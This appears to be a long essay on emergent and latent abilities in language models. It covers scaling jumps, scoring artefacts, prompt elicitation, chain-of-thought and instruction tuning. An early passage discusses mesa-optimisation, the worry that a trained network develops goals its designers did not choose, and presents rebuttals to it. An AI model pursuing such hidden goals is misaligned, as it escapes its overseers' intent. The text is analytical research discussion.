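The experiments behind the remark had little to do with size. Adam Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) describes them for LessWrong readers. Botvinick's group used reinforcement learning to train a network with memory on a series of related tasks. In one task, copied from an experiment on monkeys, the network chose between two images whose chances of bringing a reward changed from time to time. After the researchers fixed its weights, the network kept improving within each task.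 Like people, it learned faster when rewards were volatile than when they were stable. The researchers had not set out to build a system that learns this way. They concluded that such learning will emerge whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes that memory, and the tasks resemble each other.

Scholl, who did not work in machine learning, "felt alarmed". He took the result as tentative evidence for mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself becomes an optimiser, possibly with a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. If this happens by default, designers could build a system whose goals they did not choose and do not know about.

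Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent that does not know which of two options gives more reward has to try both and remember the results, so any good strategy for such a task will look like learning. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who had introduced the idea of mesa-optimisation, agreed that the result was not new and said it was not evidence about the network's internal structure. One reader who had called the post evidence for the scaling hypothesis became less sure after reading Shah's comment.

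Shah's objection is convincing about goals. A network can keep track of which image earns a reward without having any goal beyond what its training rewarded. But his objection also makes the ability look less mysterious, which matters for Gwern's use of it. If three known conditions are enough to produce learning to learn, anyone who knows them can forecast it. Botvinick's result supports the claim that abilities can appear without anyone designing them, but counts somewhat against the claim that they are unpredictable.

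### Steinhardt's argument from broken trends

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made the most careful version of the safety argument. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he complained that researchers had identified emergence as a central theme without drawing the conclusion that AI systems can change quickly. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) separates emergence from phase transitions, two of the ideas that others had combined. Steinhardt defines emergence as a qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase. It can be gradual, and he calls it a phase transition only when it is sharp.

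Few-shot learning is one of Steinhardt's four main examples. He called it "unexpected" and stressed that nobody had explicitly trained the models for it. He also pointed to GPT-3's translation scores, which rise from about 5 to 25 BLEU between roughly 100 and 400 million parameters. The jump is real, but it fits badly with his statement that the ability only appeared at large scales, because the model that reached 25 BLEU was about a quarter the size of the largest GPT-2. Steinhardt attributed the difference to the training data and said that it did not affect his basic point.

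His other examples are the rise of machine learning once storage became cheap, the success of deep networks once computing became cheap, and "grokking". In grokking, a small network fits its training problems perfectly after about 1,000 steps but begins to solve new ones only after about 100,000. The change comes from longer training rather than a larger model, so it is a loose parallel to GPT-3's arithmetic.

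Steinhardt dated the four shifts to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He argued that if surprises are becoming more common, extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because extrapolating that trend means expecting other trends to break. Four hand-picked cases can't establish that surprises are becoming more common, and recent cases come to mind more easily. He acknowledged both problems but offered to bet on further transitions. A commenter objected that all of his evidence came from experiments, and that he had not shown that philosophical argument predicts such shifts any better. Steinhardt replied that data and philosophy had different strengths. He guessed that most of the field relied on data for 95 percent of its predictions and on philosophy for 5 percent, and he wanted a split closer to even.

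*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) uses thought experiments as a guide to what future systems may do. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) proposes a test by which an ability is a good candidate to appear later if it would lower the training loss and current models lack it. This test works well for in-context learning and addition. But very many abilities would help predict text, and the test does not show when any of them will appear.

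### Jumps and how people score them

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022), a sceptical LessWrong post, calls the term "phase change" for these jumps a "terrible abuse" of terminology. It points out that most of GPT-3's scores rise smoothly with size, and that the clear exceptions are addition, subtraction and symbol removal. One commenter suggested that the exceptions arise because an exact-match test is a "fragile" measure, since one wrong piece makes the whole answer wrong. The commenter compared it to an agent learning to cross a bridge. The agent seems to learn all at once if people record only whether it reached the far side, but recording how far it got shows steady progress.

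A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the standard definition of "emergent" in its abrupt sense in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They gathered published results for GPT-3 and four model families from Google and DeepMind rather than training new models. They then plotted the results against the computation used in training and looked for curves that stay near chance before rising well above it.

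"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones. Arithmetic performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but only at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA, so the threshold varies between models. Nostalgebraist had listed WiC, a test of word meaning, among the tasks on which GPT-3 did not improve with size, but Google's PaLM rose above chance on it at 540 billion parameters.

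Wei and colleagues were looking for jumps, so their collection can't show how common jumps are. They also saw the problem with exact-match scoring but thought it didn't fully explain the jumps, since some occurred on multiple-choice tests.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent emergent abilities mainly to scoring. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with the same probability, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the fifth power.

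| Accuracy per token | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 |

If three models of increasing size had these accuracies, a graph of accuracy per token would show steady progress, while a graph of accuracy on whole answers would show an ability emerge from near-zero accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how researchers measure it. They gave models of the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted how many tokens of an answer needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the exact-match score but used many more questions, the small models scored above chance. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules,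 exact match and a multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergence in small image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

The same correction can be applied roughly to OpenAI's original scores. Treat every two-digit sum as having three digits and every three-digit sum as having four, which is the most favourable assumption for Schaeffer and colleagues, and take the matching root of each score. In percent, this gives:

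| Few-shot addition | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit, whole answer | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Two-digit, per digit | 45 | 49 | 82 | 100 |
| Three-digit, whole answer | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit, per digit | 29 | 31 | 54 | 95 |

Measured by per-digit accuracy, the famous jump in three-digit addition between the two largest models is an unremarkable rise from 54 to 95 percent across a thirteenfold increase in size. But between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, per-digit accuracy rises by 33 points on two-digit sums and 23 points on three-digit sums, after rising only a few points over the previous, proportionally larger increase in size. The scoring rule therefore explains much of the abruptness in GPT-3's arithmetic, but probably not all of it.

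The argument from scoring does not affect the claim that nobody trained for the ability, and it only partly affects the claim that nobody could have forecast it. A smooth measure gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate, but they still have to choose the right task to measure before the ability is obvious.

Sudden improvement on a strict score can also matter in practice. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake means failure, a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step it will finish 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it will finish 90 percent of the time. Someone worried about what a model could do with such a task has good reason to count only complete successes.

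### Emergence as in-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* Most reports of emergence came from few-shot tests or from models tuned to follow instructions. In both cases, they argued, the score mixes the ability being tested with the model's skill at using its prompt. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks with 18 models, from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared results with and without worked examples and instruction tuning.

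"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" tested models without few-shot examples or instruction tuning and found no evidence that reasoning abilities emerge. It attributed what the models could do to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, and suggested that instruction tuning mainly makes it easier for models to use in-context learning. The paper argued that this should ease worries about safety, since a model that only follows its prompt is less likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody knows about.

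GPT-3's arithmetic fits this account poorly. With no examples, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 15.4 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model to 76.9 percent in the largest, and on three-digit addition from 1.4 to 34.2 percent. The largest model might have memorised the two-digit sums, but it is unlikely to have memorised the three-digit ones. Failure without examples also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because the prompt may not have made the task clear. And in-context learning is itself an ability that nobody trained for, so attributing the other abilities to it still leaves one large emergent ability. The reassurance about safety is even weaker, since anyone can put examples in a prompt.

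### Forecasts from loss and from small models

Since 2023, researchers have become better at forecasting scores on tests they already have. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The company extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which avoids some of the distortion that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

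In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's loss on the correct answers from its size and training data, and then its accuracy from that loss. Using small models that took 1 percent of the target models' computation, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 2 points on four multiple-choice tests. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict accuracy without first predicting the loss. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in computation on several common tests, for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

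These successes may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data and found that task scores closely followed the expected trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. The link between loss and ability also looks loose in OpenAI's recent base models, where loss fell much faster without a matching speed-up in measured ability.

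Light fine-tuning can give some warning of a jump in ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models that still performed at chance on a task and found that the jump then appeared at a smaller scale. They measured how far it shifted with the amount of fine-tuning data, and could sometimes predict when ordinary few-shot prompting would start to work in models trained with up to about four times as much computation. This is useful for someone planning the next model, but the step to GPT-3 was larger than that, since it took more than ten times the computation of the next-largest model in its series.

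Luck in training may also make jumps hard to forecast. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times on tasks such as counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. At some sizes, a network learned the task either well or hardly at all. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but a series with one network of each size could show either a steady climb or a sudden leap. Brown and colleagues reported one model of each size, so the jump in addition between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters might have come at a smaller or larger size in a second series.

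## What it means for an ability to be latent

A model can score badly on a test because it lacks an ability, or because the test did not bring it out. In July 2020, Gwern reminded other GPT-3 users on Twitter that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A reader copied the remark into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter.

If GPT-3 gives right answers that it could hardly have reached by luck, it must have some way of producing them. If it gives wrong answers, the prompt or the settings used to generate the text may be at fault. Gwern compared this with giving a child an IQ test, which the child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. When GPT-3 failed at a task he tried, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked eventually. He wondered what other abilities were "latent" and would appear only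 when someone stumbled on the right prompt.

### How a test can hide an ability

Gwern blamed most of GPT-3's errors on its short context window, poor prompts, tokenisation or random sampling.

A poor prompt could be the start of too many kinds of text. The question "how many eyes does a horse have" might open a joke, and GPT-3 may continue it as one. Gwern suggested imagining what a person would make of the prompt if it arrived in an email with no explanation. In *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti asked GPT-3 for stories with the same title and author, changing only the line that introduced them. He published the first five stories for each of four introductions, without picking the best. He judged the stories introduced as "award winning" to be better written. Even though the requests were clear, 4 of his 24 attempts produced something other than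 a story, such as a copyright notice.

Tokenisation hides individual letters and digits from GPT-3, which may receive the number 70710 as one token or several, depending on the surrounding text. Gwern reported that GPT-3's arithmetic improved several-fold when users put commas in long numbers, and that it solved more anagrams when they put spaces between the letters. GPT-3's low scores on some of OpenAI's puzzles may therefore partly reflect how OpenAI formatted them.

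The effect of random sampling depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.4 and the right answer 0.6, split evenly between three wordings that start with different tokens. At temperature 0 it will be wrong every time, and at temperature 1 it will be right 60 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* wrote that some widely shared failures came about this way. But for questions with a single short answer, the problem is usually that a high temperature makes the program pick a wrong answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

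### Sorting lists and comparing meanings

One of the clearest examples appears in a comment by janus on nostalgebraist's essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five whole numbers. It got 28 percent right with a plain description of the task and no examples, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with no examples but a prompt written like the documentation of a Python function.

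The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Even with the plain description, GPT-3 showed some ability to sort, and the prompt mainly affected how reliably it used that ability. A few-shot score is also not an upper limit, since ten examples did much worse than the Python prompt with none.

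It is less clear what ability the Python prompt brought out. janus thought that GPT-3 had learned the pattern needed to sort such lists but sometimes failed to use it. nostalgebraist doubted that the network contained anything like a sorting algorithm. He suspected that it had compressed memories of many programming tutorials that showed short lists before and after sorting, and that a kind of average over these was usually enough for small numbers. He took the dependence on wording as a sign of this, because GPT-3 handled English syntax reliably in any context. If he was right, the latent ability was sorting short lists of small numbers, and accuracy should fall steeply on longer lists.

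WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a weaker case of latent ability than its reputation suggests. Matt Brockman, a programmer, reportedly used better prompts to close half the gap between GPT-3 and the best fine-tuned model. GPT-3 had scored 49.4 percent on the official test and the fine-tuned model 76.1, so closing half the gap would mean a score of about 63. Gwern put the improved score at over 70. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do*, measured a lower score than either for the original model, 60 percent on the development set, where OpenAI had reported 55.3.

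Brockman's few-shot prompts contained ten examples that explained what the word meant in each sentence before giving a verdict. One example explained that doors which "admit onto the yard" provide passage, while a man who "admitted his errors" takes responsibility. The original GPT-3 scored 60 percent with the examples in plain text, and 57 and 55 percent with them in two layouts resembling computer code. It scored 47 percent with a code-like prompt that had no examples.

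The development set has about 640 questions, so a score of 60 percent is too far above chance to be luck. GPT-3 could do part of the task, although getting four in ten questions wrong is a poor result. The later model text-davinci-002 scored 39 percent with the plain layout and 65 percent with code. Someone who had tried only the plain layout would have concluded that the model did worse than chance.

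### Marcus and Davis test common sense

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They reported major problems in every domain of reasoning they tested. In one example, someone with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead."

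OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests and counts 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the questions to be hard and included some near-duplicates. They had also tried the questions first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that it answered well.

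Gwern objected to using AI Dungeon because its makers had fine-tuned the model on adventure stories and players had little control over the settings. He pointed out that GPT-3 itself later solved about half of the questions the game had failed. His general advice on prompts also suggests a reason for the grape juice answer. Writers seldom mention irrelevant details, so a story that mentions a stuffy nose and a strange drink probably ends badly.

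The settings made a large difference too. Summers-Stay ran most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, with some other adjustments. The first 45 tests in the list, on biological and physical reasoning, had the following results.

| Setting | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

These tests include 22 prompts that Summers-Stay ran at both settings. GPT-3 succeeded at least once on 15 of them, but both times on only one. Readers would therefore credit it with far more common sense if they judged it by its best attempt than if they required consistent answers.

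The successes need checking as well. At temperature 0, GPT-3's completions also put the drinker in hospital after a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis counted all three as successes. But a model that ended every such story in disaster would have produced the same results, along with the death by grape juice. The three successes do not show that GPT-3 could tell harmful liquids from harmless ones. Gwern's maxim holds only for successes that would be unlikely without the ability, and checking that usually requires a contrasting case, such as a harmless drink in the same story.

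A larger model's success does not show that the smaller one had a latent ability. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander bet that greater size would fix failures like those Marcus had collected. Even if he is right, the larger model may have learned something that GPT-3 never did.

### Defining latent ability

In an appendix to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a GPT model trained further on computer code, Chen and colleagues defined a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. They gave two conditions, either of which is sufficient. The first is that people can get the model to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning it on much less data than it was originally trained on, by altering the network directly, or by some other technique that uses existing abilities rather than adding new ones. The second is that the model can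 do another task that is known to require doing this one.

The definition lets people distinguish a model that cannot write good code from one that can but does not. The first condition excludes techniques that add new abilities, but it gives no way to tell which techniques do so. Because the conditions are only sufficient, a model that meets neither might still be capable.

Both problems become more manageable if a claim of latent ability names the methods and the budget. The budget covers such things as the number of prompts tried, the number of labelled examples, the number of answers generated per question and the hours of work. A model then has a latent ability if these methods, within this budget, raise its score on new questions well above what earlier prompts achieved, without supplying the ability themselves. The size of the latent ability is

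```
best score with the stated methods and budget − best score with earlier prompts
```

Whether an ability is latent depends on what people have managed to get out of a model as well as on what is in it. GPT-3 scored 76 at sorting five numbers with janus's prompts and 28 with only the plain description. If people had tried only the plain description, the model's latent ability relative to janus's prompts was therefore 48 points. If they had also tried ten examples, it was 26 points. Once janus had published the result, none of this ability was latent any more, although the model had not changed.

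### Separating elicitation from help

The difficult condition is that the methods must not supply the ability. If a prompt asks for a sorted list and also contains the sorted list, the model only has to copy it. Retrying can help just as much. A program that shuffles five numbers at random will almost certainly produce the right order at least once in a thousand attempts, but a person who then picks out that attempt has done the sorting.

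A useful test compares how many bits of information the person supplies with how many the result contains. Picking one attempt out of n supplies at most log2(n) bits, or about 10 for a thousand attempts. If guessing succeeds with probability p, a success contains log2(1/p) bits. A random ordering of five different numbers is correctly sorted with probability 1/120, so a correct answer contains log2(120), or about 6.9 bits. The person's choice could have supplied all of them, so one success in a thousand attempts is no evidence that the model can sort.

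A list of 20 numbers, by contrast, has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so specifying the correct one takes about 61 bits. A person who picks it out of a thousand attempts supplies only about 10 of them. A model that sorted such a list once in a thousand attempts would therefore do far better than chance. The ability would be real but of little use unless someone could easily recognise the right answer. With computer code this is often possible, because a program can run each attempt and check the output.

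It also matters whether a person or the model picks the output. Gwern used to read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but needed to read only three to five of GPT-3's. His choice supplied up to 6.6 bits of information for GPT-2 and no more than 2.3 for GPT-3. OpenAI's service could also generate several answers and keep the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This takes more computing time, but nobody outside the model supplies any information about the answer.

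The criterion also works for choosing between prompts. Brockman tried three few-shot layouts on WiC, and choosing the best of three supplies at most 1.6 bits. Getting 60 percent of 640 two-way questions right by pure guessing would take at least 18 bits of luck, so his choice of layout can't explain the score. In general, each new question the model answers correctly adds information to the results but not to the prompt. This is why researchers should test a prompt on questions they didn't use to choose it.

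A prompt with few bits can still teach a new ability if it explains a method. For example, a few sentences can describe how to sort, and a model that followed them could then sort any number of lists. If the model failed without them, its latent ability was following instructions, and it learned to sort from the prompt. Repeating the test without the explanation can check for this. Brockman's examples are a borderline case, because they demonstrate a procedure (define the word twice, then compare), but the model still has to know what the words in each new question mean.

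Fine-tuning raises the same problem on a larger scale. A hundred pairs of French and English sentences contain only a small part of either vocabulary, so a model that translates new sentences well after training on them must have learned most of its French earlier. But a million pairs could have taught it the language. For datasets between these sizes, one can train a randomly initialized network on the same examples for comparison. If that network stays at chance while the pretrained model succeeds, the difference comes from pretraining, although pretraining may have supplied only a good starting point for learning the task.

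nostalgebraist thought that this problem matters little in practice. Researchers had found that they could get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a network's bias terms, which are constants added at each step of the calculation. He read this as making patterns that the network already recognised more or less prominent. That is plausible for the standard language tests he had in mind, but it does not guarantee that fine-tuning adds nothing on a task unlike anything in the training text.

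### Whether anyone can refute the claim

One objection to the idea of latent abilities is that nobody can prove that a model lacks one. Whenever a prompt fails, someone can reply that another might have worked. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so the number of possible full-length prompts has more than 9,600 digits, far too many to try. Worse, the claim that some prompt would work is nearly empty if any prompt is allowed, since for almost any question there is a prompt that contains the answer.

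The claim that a model has a latent ability becomes testable once the method and budget are fixed. For example, someone might predict that one person, writing up to 20 prompts in a day and choosing between them with 100 labelled questions, can get GPT-3 to answer 70 percent of 1,000 new WiC questions correctly, with one answer per question at temperature 0. If that prediction failed, 2,000 prompts might still succeed, but that would be a different claim with a different budget. The right budget depends on the purpose. To predict what the public will get out of a model, testers need to allow for as much effort as the public will put in.

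A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* proposed something similar in 2020. People would write down an exact method for getting GPT-3 to judge whether the brackets in a text balance, including when to stop, and several investigators would then measure how often it worked. According to the post, casual experiments fall short of this because users retry until they get a good answer, trim the text that follows it, and share only the interesting results. Critics can be selective too. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis described his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story.

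Failures are also evidence that a model lacks an ability, though not proof. Suppose each serious prompt would have a 30 percent chance of bringing out the ability if the model had it. The chance that ten such prompts all fail is then 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so someone who began with even odds that the ability was there should now put them at about 1 to 35. This assumes that the prompts fail independently, which they won't if they share an unsuitable number format or temperature setting, so failures on ten varied prompts are much stronger evidence than failures on ten versions of the same sentence.

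Gwern did conclude that GPT-3 lacked some abilities when he had good grounds. He argued that it could not rhyme properly, and that no prompt would change this, because its tokens don't show how words sound. Many users tried to prove him wrong but got only common rhymes that the model could have memorised. He also tested it on parity, asking it to answer 0 or 1 according to whether a count was even or odd. However many examples he added, the model gave each answer a probability of almost exactly one half. This is stronger evidence than a run of wrong answers, because even a weak ability hidden by sampling should have shifted the probabilities.

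### Why few-shot scores mislead in both directions

In his 2021 essay, nostalgebraist argued that few-shot tests understate every model's ability but can exaggerate how much ability grows with size. GPT-3 learned to predict many kinds of writer, including ignorant ones, and gets no reward for showing what it can do. A low score may therefore mean only that the prompt did not make clear that the answer should be correct. But larger models are better at working out the intended task from the prompt, and readers tend to mistake that improvement for greater skill at the task itself.

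Suppose a small model can correctly answer 60 percent of the questions on a test but recognises the task only half the time, while a large model can answer 70 percent and recognises the task nine times in ten. They will score about 30 and 63 percent. Both scores understate the models' ability, and they make the large model seem more than twice as able as the small one, when it is only a sixth more able.

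Prompt writers add a further bias. When someone has refined a prompt over many attempts, the score reflects that person's skill as well as the model's ability. nostalgebraist asked whether anyone had put as much effort into prompts for GPT-2. The choice of prompt can also decide which of two models looks better. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, tried a range of few-shot prompts on film reviews. Two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, averaged 69.4 and 67.4 percent accuracy. The standard deviation across prompts was about 8 points for each, so a single prompt could easily have put either one ahead.

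nostalgebraist's main example was BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most of the tasks where OpenAI had compared them, GPT-3 did about as well with a few examples in its prompt. He concluded that either GPT-3 was far more able than its few-shot scores suggested, or the extra size had added remarkably little, and that no amount of prompting could settle which.

He proposed what he called ecological evaluation, in which the model or a system built around it gains something by using the ability, as a mouse gets food by solving a maze. Researchers could fine-tune the model on the task, or make it part of an agent that earns rewards for succeeding. When he published the draft in November 2021, he added a correction noting that P-tuning, which uses training to find an effective prompt, had already enabled GPT models to match BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.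 He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The essay also forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. That forecast now looks wrong, but the argument about measurement does not depend on it.

Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might also fail to reach an ability that the model has. nostalgebraist agreed that they, like every test, give only a lower bound on what the model can do, but thought their failures more informative than those of a prompt. If the model has the ability and it would help, each training step pushes the model towards using it, whereas a failed prompt does nothing to improve the next attempt. Anyone arguing that an ability is absent therefore has good reason to include fine-tuning among the stated methods, provided that the training data are too few to teach the ability.

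## How much unused ability later methods found

Gwern suspected in 2020 that GPT-3 had abilities for which nobody had yet found the right prompt. Researchers have since got far better results from language models without enlarging them, by changing the prompt, generating many answers to each question, or training the model a little more. These gains support Gwern's suspicion only if the method didn't teach the model the ability. They are also the strongest evidence about GPT-3 when they come from the model OpenAI released in 2020, but many of the best-known figures come from successors that OpenAI had trained further.

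### Writing out the steps

An ordinary few-shot prompt for arithmetic word problems contains questions followed by bare answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The prompt includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, rather than just the answer 11. The paper used the same eight examples for four collections of problems, without changing the model's weights.

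Chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model examples with the reasoning written out, raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. It raised the score of a model labelled "GPT-3 175B" from 15.6 to 46.9 percent, but this was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

An appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives results for the original GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps. One prompt included no examples and only added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

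| Model | No examples | Eight examples, answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Ordinary examples raise the 2020 GPT-3 model's zero-shot score by less than 5 points. Showing the working in those examples raises it by another 36 points. GPT-3 therefore had a large latent ability to solve these problems compared with what ordinary few-shot prompts showed, although it still got more than half of them wrong.

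The eight solutions might have taught GPT-3 how to solve such problems, but "Let's think step by step" contains no method to teach, and it still raised the score by almost 16 points. The solutions added another 25 points, though the experiment can't separate the effect of teaching from that of a clearer layout.

GPT-3 had been able to work out the answers in writing since 2020, but this doesn't mean it already knew them. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA and PaLM produce a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra computation but no written steps, and this didn't help. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, though it should have if the prompt merely activated relevant knowledge. The models had to write down intermediate results and then use them.

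Smaller models had little of this ability. With worked solutions in the prompt, the original GPT-3 models with about 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored 4.3, 1.8 and 6.3 percent on MultiArith. With ordinary examples they scored 5.2, 5.2 and 4.0 percent, and the largest GPT-3 model scored only 8.1. The ability did grow with scale, but ordinary prompts hardly showed it. Anyone who had plotted the ordinary few-shot scores would have seen a nearly flat curve and might have concluded, as nostalgebraist did about several other tasks, that more scale would not help much.

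The method also has limits. It slightly lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on single-step problems, and the step-by-step sentence lowered the model's score on a common-sense test from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Results also depended heavily on the wording. When Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith with the same model, accuracy ranged from 9.3 to 78.7 percent. "Let's think" scored 57.5 percent, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent, slightly worse than adding no sentence.

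One of the 16 prompts was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in 2021 without measuring its effect. It scored 72.2 percent. People had known roughly what to write for more than a year before anyone published how much it helped.

### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers that people had written. They then used reinforcement learning to make it produce the kinds of answers that people rated highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, 85 percent of the time over those of GPT-3, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175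 billion.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this process can be thought of as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It reasoned that the extra training could teach little that was new because it used less than 2 percent of the computation and data of the original training. That is a sensible starting assumption, but a small amount of training can still teach a narrow skill. The evaluators' preferences don't settle whether GPT-3 already had the abilities either, because they mostly show whether an answer did what the user had asked. Evaluators will prefer a small model that answers a question to a large one that continues it with more questions.

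The MultiArith scores are a better check. With "Let's think step by step", OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned model of the same family, scored 47.8 percent, against 19.0 for the 2020 model. With eight worked solutions it scored 36.8, below the 2020 model's 44.3. Tuning seems to have made the model respond better to a bare instruction, which supports OpenAI's account. If tuning had taught the model to reason about arithmetic, both scores should have been higher than the 2020 model's. This is only one test, though, and Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot prompt once.

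The same argument doesn't work for text-davinci-002, which scores much higher throughout. OpenAI built it on a model that had also trained on a large amount of computer code, so its 93.0 percent on MultiArith is weak evidence of unused ability in the GPT-3 of 2020, although people often cite its results that way.

### Gains measured in training computation

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare across tests, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the new method. The gain was more than 5 for most of the methods they surveyed, which included prompting, tools and ways of choosing between answers, and more than 20 for some. Fine-tuning a model to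 use such a method typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

With ordinary examples in the prompt, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 17.9 percent of the GSM8K problems. With worked solutions in the prompt, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 29.9 percent. Both were trained on the same data, so the larger model had used about 8.7 times as much computation (540/62). Step-by-step prompting therefore raised the smaller model's score more than an 8.7-fold increase in training computation would have. It is unclear how large an increase would have matched the prompting, because there was no larger PaLM model to compare.

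On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the worked solutions lowered the 62-billion-parameter model's score from 48.2 to 46.7 percent, so the gain there is below 1. The inventors of a method usually publish results on tasks it suits, so published gains probably overstate how much it helps on other tasks.

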